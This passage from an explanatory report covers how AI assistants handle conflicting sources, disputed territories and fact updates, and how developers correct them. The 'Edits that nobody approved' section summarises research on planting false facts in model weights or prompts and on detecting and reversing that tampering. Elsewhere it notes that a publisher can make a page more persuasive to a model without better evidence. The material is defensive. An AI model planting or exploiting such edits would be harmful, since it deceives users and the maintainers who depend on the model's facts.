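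The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave two small GPT-5.4 models and the open Qwen3-32B conflicting pages on 100 contentious questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. They split the reports into single claims and compared each claim with every page. For between 51% and 54% of the claims, one page supported the claim and another contradicted it. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share by less than two percentage points. More detailed rules did no better, and in Qwen3 they raised the share to 56%.

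These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If a report says "the first study found a benefit, and the second found none", the measure can count the two claims as conflicting even though the report is balanced. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason the detailed rules, which asked for attribution, failed to help.

Their other experiment is more encouraging. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with ten search results in the context. They then showed each model where its sources conflicted and let it answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only asked for care with the evidence. Among the questions with a detected conflict, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. One model, for example, first answered correctly that Singapore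 bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing it was also illegal.

An operator can also check for missed conflicts. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), a grader decides whether the sources a search agent found contradict each other on a central point. Differences in level of detail don't count as contradictions. If the sources conflict and the agent blended them into one conclusion without comment, the grader marks the conflict as missed.

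### What makes a page convincing to a model

When a model does pick a side, it may do so for poor reasons. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that argued for opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded which passage the answer followed. A passage's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it.

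Relevance to the question had the most effect on a page's win rate. Adding a line at the top that said which question the page addressed raised the rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral, which people tend to find persuasive, either had no effect or lowered it. The models tested, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old, but the result shows how a publisher could get a chatbot to favor its page without offering better evidence.

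In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the source of conflicting information affects which version 13 open models favour. They took records of fictional people, buildings and events from an existing dataset, altered one detail at a time to make 7,440 conflicting pairs, and attributed each record to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

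Repetition overturned this order. When the same record appeared twice under one social media user's name, all 13 models moved towards it and away from the government agency's version, although no one else had confirmed it. When a single copy carried two users' names, the models still favoured the agency. So the repeated text caused the shift, rather than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. For one small model, extra training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect by 79%.

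The models in the experiment had to choose between two options without reasoning first, so current assistants may do better. Tracing copies to their origin, as with the Pravda network's articles, would also reduce the effect. Preferring government sources does not help with sovereignty disputes, because the governments are the parties to them.

### When the answer depends on the language

People on opposite sides of a border dispute often ask about it in different languages. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built the BorderLines benchmark from Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. It has 726 questions about 251 territories, in 49 languages. For each territory, the questions ask which claimant it belongs to, in each claimant's main language and in English.

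For the 161 territories with a known controlling country, the researchers compared how often GPT-4 named that country when they asked in its own language ($C$) and in its rivals' languages ($N$). Their measure of bias is the relative gap, $(C - N)/N$. They also tried telling the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper or as a citizen of the claimant country:

| Instruction | Controller's language | Rivals' languages | Relative gap |
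|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
| UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Citizen of the claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the average gap, but three case studies show that it was unreliable. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia in Russian and to Ukraine in Ukrainian, and the peacekeeper instruction made both answers "Ukraine". For the Golan Heights, the plain prompt gave "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but the peacekeeper instruction gave "Israel" in Hebrew and "Syria" in Arabic. It also introduced a difference between the answers about Taiwan, which had agreed under the plain prompt.

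The test required GPT-4 to pick one country every time, so it gave no credit for the best answer, which is to describe the dispute. In some replies, GPT-4 still added that other countries disagreed.

Deciding what counts as a good answer is also difficult in later studies. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covers four East Asian disputes, including the one over the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. Answers often favoured Korea when the question was in Korean, but rarely favoured Japan when it was in Japanese. Open questions produced the most neutral or non-committal replies, many of which the study counted as invalid.

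In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Answers containing phrases such as "One China principle" failed automatically, so even an accurate description of Beijing's position would fail if it used that name.

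Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias. The paper's scores don't support that, since at least four models did equally well in both languages. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question, Llama 3.3 70B passed nine in each language, and Qwen3 Max passed none. The largest gap Ko highlights is for DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suspects deliberate propaganda aimed at English speakers, but with ten questions even a gap of four could be due to chance (an exact version of the test Ko uses gives a p-value of at least 0.125).

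A maintainer can check more fairly how a model handles a territorial dispute by asking it the same open question in each claimant's language and comparing the facts in the answers. The answers should agree on who controls the territory, who claims it and since when, though their emphasis may differ.

### What the model should say, and who decides

One position is that a model should state the majority view. This suits scientific questions where the evidence strongly favours one answer, and software that needs a single value, such as a form with one box for the country. For sovereignty, though, it is unclear whose majority counts. The UN resolution on Crimea passed with 100 votes in favour, 11 against and 58 abstentions, so it had the support of about 52% of the 193 member states but about 90% of those that voted yes or no.

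A second position is to list the main views and who holds them, which is what Cattan and colleagues expect for conflicting opinions. This makes the answer longer, and somebody still has to choose which views to include and in what order, so Sanger's objection still applies, though less strongly. The approach also does harm when a model applies it to settled facts. In Cattan and colleagues' tests, a common error on questions without a real conflict was to express doubt or offer several possible answers.

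The third option is to decline to answer. An operator may prefer this because it avoids offending anyone. But it withholds facts that both sides accept, such as whose police patrol the streets, and Ko scores it as a mild form of censorship. When a question is ambiguous, it is better to ask the user what they meant, an option Wan and colleagues mention.

For a disputed territory, the second position seems best, provided the answer begins with the facts nobody contests. For example, "Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014; Ukraine claims it, and the UN General Assembly has affirmed Ukraine's borders" is short enough for most uses, and a maintainer can check and update each part separately.

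Somebody still has to approve such wordings. Developers do so when they choose training data and write instructions, and operators can add their own. Governments may also intervene. Ko notes that Chinese rules on online content forbid material that "endangers national security", which Beijing takes to include discussion of Taiwan's sovereignty. Schuster and colleagues decline to recommend any ranking of sources. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but point out that interest groups can capture an institution and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account.

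OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, shows how hard the decision is even with a simple rule. Its rule is to record what is true on the ground. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *WikiProject Crimea*, the project's data working group at one point recognised Russia's control of Crimea, but said it took no position on whether that control was legal. The foundation behind the map reversed the decision without explanation, and later argued that Crimea needed a special exemption. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, the situation on the ground kept changing, and the page advises against redrawing borders daily to follow the front line.

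## Choosing and running an update routine

A maintainer can usually use different methods for different facts. The same assistant can search for today's prices, read its version number from the system prompt and name the capital of France from its weights. Which method suits a fact depends largely on how often the fact changes, how much harm an outdated answer does, whether users need the fact combined with others, and whether the model can search when it answers.

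The rate of change is the easiest to put into numbers. If a fact changes $c$ times a year and each update takes $d$ days to reach users, answers are out of date for about $cd/365$ of the time, as long as that share is well below 1. With a delay of 18 days, a fact that changes once a year is out of date 5% of the time, and one that changes every month is out of date 59% of the time. Potential harm has to be considered separately, because an outdated drug dose can injure someone on the first day, while naming a football club's previous manager may do no harm all season.

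| Kind of fact | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated answer could injure someone or break the law | Retrieval from an approved store, and no answer if the search fails | The user can check the source, and a correction takes effect at once |
| Changes within days | Retrieval, with the search forced | Training and testing take longer than the fact lasts |
| One of a few facts behind many questions | A dated line in the system prompt | It needs no search, and deleting the line undoes it |
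| Users need it joined to other facts, as with a new government | Repeated search over dated entries, plus continued pretraining if the subject will matter for months | Edits seldom carry over to consequences, while varied documents can teach the links |
| No search, and a short list of separate facts | Fine-tuning on the whole list, from the original weights | The maintainer can test every item |
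| No search, and a whole field has moved on | Continued pretraining with replay | Single facts would leave the background out of date |
| Good sources dispute it | The full record in the context, with who holds each view | An edit can install only one value |
| Changes rarely and does little harm | Wait for the next model | Any change to the weights puts other answers at risk |

When a fact fits several rows, the highest one should apply. An offline medical device, for example, should give the date of its information and decline to state a current dose, however good its weight edits are.

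### A hundred thousand changes a month

Suppose an assistant has to follow 100,000 changed facts a month. That is roughly the rate at which the WikiBigEdit researchers found new or changed facts in Wikidata in 2024. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

1. The model has eight billion weights, and the maintainer controls them. A processor manages $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.
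2. Users ask a million questions a month, and 5% of them concern a fact that changed in the past 90 days. Every question triggers a search of the maintainer's own index, which adds 500 tokens to the context.
3. Indexing takes one day, including approval. Edits go in weekly after a day of testing, and LoRA updates monthly after three days. A new base model arrives every six months, with a cutoff four months before its release.
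4. Until the update arrives, every answer about a changed fact is wrong. Afterwards, the share of right answers matches published scores on reworded questions: 84.3% for retrieval and 58.3% for LoRA with merging (both from WikiBigEdit), and 57.6% for editing by fine-tuning (from a test on a much larger model).
5. Each editing run covers the whole list so far, at 7.5 hours per 100,000 facts, and no fact ever leaves the list. Each LoRA run uses 100 million tokens, half of them ordinary web text.

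If $d$ is the average delay in days and $a$ the share of right answers after the update, the share of wrong answers over the first 90 days is

$$E = \frac{d}{90} + \left(1 - \frac{d}{90}\right)(1 - a).$$

| Method | Average delay | Computing cost per month | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions about changed facts | Undoing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing | 1 day | $28 | 166 | Delete the entry |
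| Editing | 4.5 days | $47 at first, about $870 after a year | 453 | Rebuild from the original weights without it |
| Monthly LoRA | 18 days | $17 | 534 | Repeat that month's training and every later month's |
| Next base model | 7 months | None | 1,000 | Wait for another model |

Indexing performs best by a wide margin, and it would stay ahead of editing until its accuracy fell to about 55%. That can happen when the search has to find the right long document, as in MedKIT, so the index should hold short, dated statements.

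The ranking of editing and LoRA is much less certain, because the two scores come from different questions and editing was graded more strictly. The models in WikiBigEdit also answered 43.3% of the reworded questions correctly before any update, so the scores of both methods tested on it overstate how much the updates helped.

Damage to other answers could decide whether editing is worth doing. Of every 1,000 questions, 50 concern changed facts, and editing corrects about 27 of those. A drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy on the other 950 would cancel that gain. In the test behind assumption 4, general ability fell by 2.3 points after 100,000 edits. General ability is not the same as accuracy on users' questions, but the margin is small, and the second month's list would be longer than any the researchers tested.

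Computing is cheap in every row. Having a person check 1% of the claims, at two minutes each and $40 an hour, costs about $1,330 a month. With a hosted model at $3 per million tokens, the retrieved text alone would cost $1,500. Teaching the model each fact thoroughly, with 2,000 synthetic documents per fact, would cost at least $80,000 a month for the writing and about $17,000 for the training.

### What each update should record

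Wikidata's revision history shows who changed what and when. A model's maintainer needs that and more, because the claim may sit in an index, a prompt and the weights at once. An invented record could look like this:

```
update 2026-07-0412
  claim:        United Kingdom, head of government, Andy Burnham
  replaces:     Keir Starmer (now ends 20 July 2026)
  valid:        from 20 July 2026, no end date
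  source:       Associated Press report, exact passage saved
  entered:      20 July 2026, 14:10, editor A
  approved:     20 July 2026, 14:25, editor B
  applied to:   index entry 88213; weight-update list for September
  tests before: new answer 0 of 12, neighbouring facts 40 of 40
  tests after:  new answer 12 of 12, neighbouring facts 40 of 40
  to reverse:   delete entry 88213 and cached copies, restore
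                Starmer's entry; strike from list and rebuild
                from base weights
  check again:  20 October 2026
```

At 100,000 updates a month, people can't approve each one, so the "approved" line for most updates would give an automatic rule and its version, and a person would check a sample.

A missing record is very hard to reconstruct later. Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed a complaint in 2025 from a Dutch person who had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. According to the commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data is not organised by person and has no index like a search engine's. The company could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but not for every passage about someone.

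### Undoing an update

Removing a document is simple because the document affects an answer only if the search finds it. The maintainer deletes the entry, its vector, any cached copies and any summaries made from it, and the model answers the next question without it.

Reversing a weight edit depends on what the maintainer saved. A single ROME edit is the product of two vectors, which for Llama 3 8B take up about 37 kilobytes, and subtracting that product restores the old weights. After further edits, subtraction no longer works. In the two-number example, a second edit repaired a side effect of the first. Subtracting the first edit from the result gives

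$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0.75&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0.5\\1&-0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.25&-0.5\\-0.25&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,0)$ should now return itself again, but it returns $(1.25, -0.25)$, and the result for $(0,1)$ is also wrong. Both errors occur because the second edit repaired damage that no longer exists. The maintainer has to rebuild from the original weights instead.

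Once a model has trained on a document, the document's effect can't simply be subtracted. It mixes with the effects of all the other documents in the same weights, as Su and colleagues point out, and later training steps start from wherever the earlier ones ended. The dependable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the bad document and repeat the later training without it. If a false page entered in March and someone notices in September, that means repeating every run since March. Keeping each month's LoRA matrices in a separate file helps only with the latest month, because April's matrices were trained on top of March's. Storing the checkpoints is not an obstacle, since a copy of an eight-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes.

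### Edits that nobody approved

Someone with access to a model's weights could plant a false fact in them. A maintainer who has a trusted copy can detect the change by comparing checksums and undo it by restoring the copy. A checksum is a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file does. Research on detecting planted facts matters mainly to people who download a model from somebody else and have no original to compare it with.

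*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of telling edited facts from unedited ones. Its classifiers used the model's hidden states and output probabilities, and they worked on two models and four editing methods, even with little training data. But they can only check facts they are given, and a person who suspects tampering seldom knows which facts to check. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, adds that detection remains difficult when a separately trained network produces the edit, particularly if the facts differ from those the classifier was trained on.

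Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used only the model's weights to find the answer that an edit had inserted. They trained other weights in the model on 600 edited matrices so that the model could name the answer each matrix contained. On new ROME edits, the model was right at least 91% of the time, and at least 87% of the time for kinds of fact that were not in the training set.

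Their method of reversal needs no training. Any matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts in order of strength,

$$W' = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors and $s_i$ is the strength of part $i$. A planted fact has to be strong to override the old one, so it tends to end up in the first few parts. The researchers deleted the first $k$ parts and checked whether the model's next token matched its original one. In GPT-2 XL, deleting one part reversed 87% of the edits, and deleting eleven reversed 94.5%. In Llama 3 8B, one part was enough for only 5%, and fifteen were needed for 80%. Qwen2.5-7B never got above 63% and still gave the planted answer about a quarter of the time.

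The right number of parts therefore varies by model and is hard to judge without the original. The strongest parts presumably also hold ordinary knowledge, so the repaired model needs the full set of tests.

A false fact can also come in through the prompt. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes a method meant to detect text that someone has secretly added to a user's question and steer the model back to its original answer. According to *Position*, that reversal requires adding new tokens to the model's vocabulary and training them, which limits its use. An operator can more easily log the whole context of each conversation and compare it with what the system was supposed to send.

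### When a person demands a correction

The accuracy principle in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as quoted by the Carter Center, requires personal data to be accurate and "where necessary, kept up to date". Under Article 16 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), people can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected without undue delay.

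The privacy campaign group noyb has filed two complaints about ChatGPT under these rules. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct the date, saying this was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also have blocked all other information about them.

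The second is more serious. ChatGPT told a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was invented, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggests a fine. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*. noyb accepts that the false story stopped once ChatGPT began searching for people by name, but argues that the false data may still be in the model and that only full retraining could make its removal certain.

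The two errors probably need different repairs. A date of birth has a correct value, which a maintainer can put in the context or train into the model. The murder story seems to have come from no document, so removing sources would not prevent it, and even a retrained model could generate something similar. Maintainers have to train the model to answer that it has no information about a private person. Search can keep the false story out of an answer, but it doesn't correct the model, which could generate a new one when it answers without searching.

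In May 2024 a task force of the EU's national privacy authorities found that OpenAI's warnings about possible errors were useful but not enough to meet the accuracy principle (Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*). It also noted that OpenAI steers people towards erasure where correction is technically too hard (quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*). OpenAI's position has changed little since. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, it promises to consider correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". In the Dutch case, however, OpenAI agreed to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs.

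Neither noyb complaint seems to have led to a decision. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for OpenAI because the company's European base is in Dublin, passed the first to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, the last step listed in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Holmen case was still pending in late November 2026, according to noyb. Italy had fined OpenAI €15 million over other GDPR violations, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, ruling only that the case belonged to Ireland (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Italian decision had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, but that pressure without fines still led to changes such as a way to opt out of training.

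The law is unsettled. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen suggests that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it looks factual or fictional. EU governments are discussing a change that would make using personal data for AI lawful in most cases, according to *AI* by noyb, which opposes the change. It would do more to settle whether developers may train on the data than whether a model's answers must be accurate. Canadian regulators reported in 2026, and OpenAI had six months to better explain how users can challenge ChatGPT's accuracy, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

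A maintainer who gets such a request today can block the false claim at once, remove any page that contains it from the index and the next training set, and put the correct fact where a search will find it. The maintainer should then test several wordings of questions that use the name, with search on and off, and tell the person which of these steps changed the weights.

### Mixed designs

Most current assistants already combine a recent base model with search and a few lines in the system prompt. A more deliberate version of this routine adds each fact to the search index on the day someone approves it. If the fact is still correct after two months and users often ask about it, the developer also includes it in the next weight update and keeps the index entry. The wait removes many false edits before they reach the weights. After the update, the weights give the right answer when the model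 fails to search, and the index supplies the new answer when the fact next changes.

Su and colleagues combine retrieval and weight changes more closely, by storing changes for each document, applying them for one question and then removing them. Preparing the changes took 84 milliseconds per document for an eight-billion-weight model, so 100,000 documents would take about 2.3 hours. Applying them added 6 to 15 milliseconds per question. The drawback is storage. Even a one-billion-weight model needs a few hundred kilobytes per document, or tens of gigabytes for 100,000 documents. The preparatory training also has to match the subject. A three-billion-weight model prepared on general questions scored 45.5% on medical ones, against 59.7% for the untouched model.

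### Signs that a routine is failing

A model can score well through several rounds of weight updates and then suddenly get worse. When Su and colleagues trained a model on an increasing number of documents, its average score rose from 30.7 after 2,500 documents to 31.9 after 7,500, then dropped to 27.8 after 10,000. A maintainer who had stopped testing after three good rounds would have missed the drop. Every round therefore needs a test on the same set of questions unrelated to the updates. A lower score on that set is a reason to return to the last checkpoint that passed and use the retrieval index for updates in the meantime.

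The most direct measure of an update routine is the time between a change in the world and the model's first correct answer about it. The maintainer should measure this delay on a random sample of the month's changes, because well-known changes reach the model by many routes. On a test of 400 facts with a true accuracy of 84%, chance can move the score by about 3.6 points either way, so a single two-point drop is little evidence of a problem, but three drops in a row are worth investigating.

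Other signs point to particular faults. If the model still answers the original questions correctly but fails reworded ones, it has learned the wording more than the facts. If logs show fewer searches on subjects where the operator requires a search, the rule that forces the search has stopped working.

Some failures are procedural. Recheck dates pass without anyone rechecking the facts, or an approver accepts thousands of updates and never rejects one. If users have to report the same error twice, the correction probably reached only one of the places where the old claim was stored. Staff can test whether the recorded instructions for reversing an update still work by doing a timed practice reversal with a harmless fact every few months.
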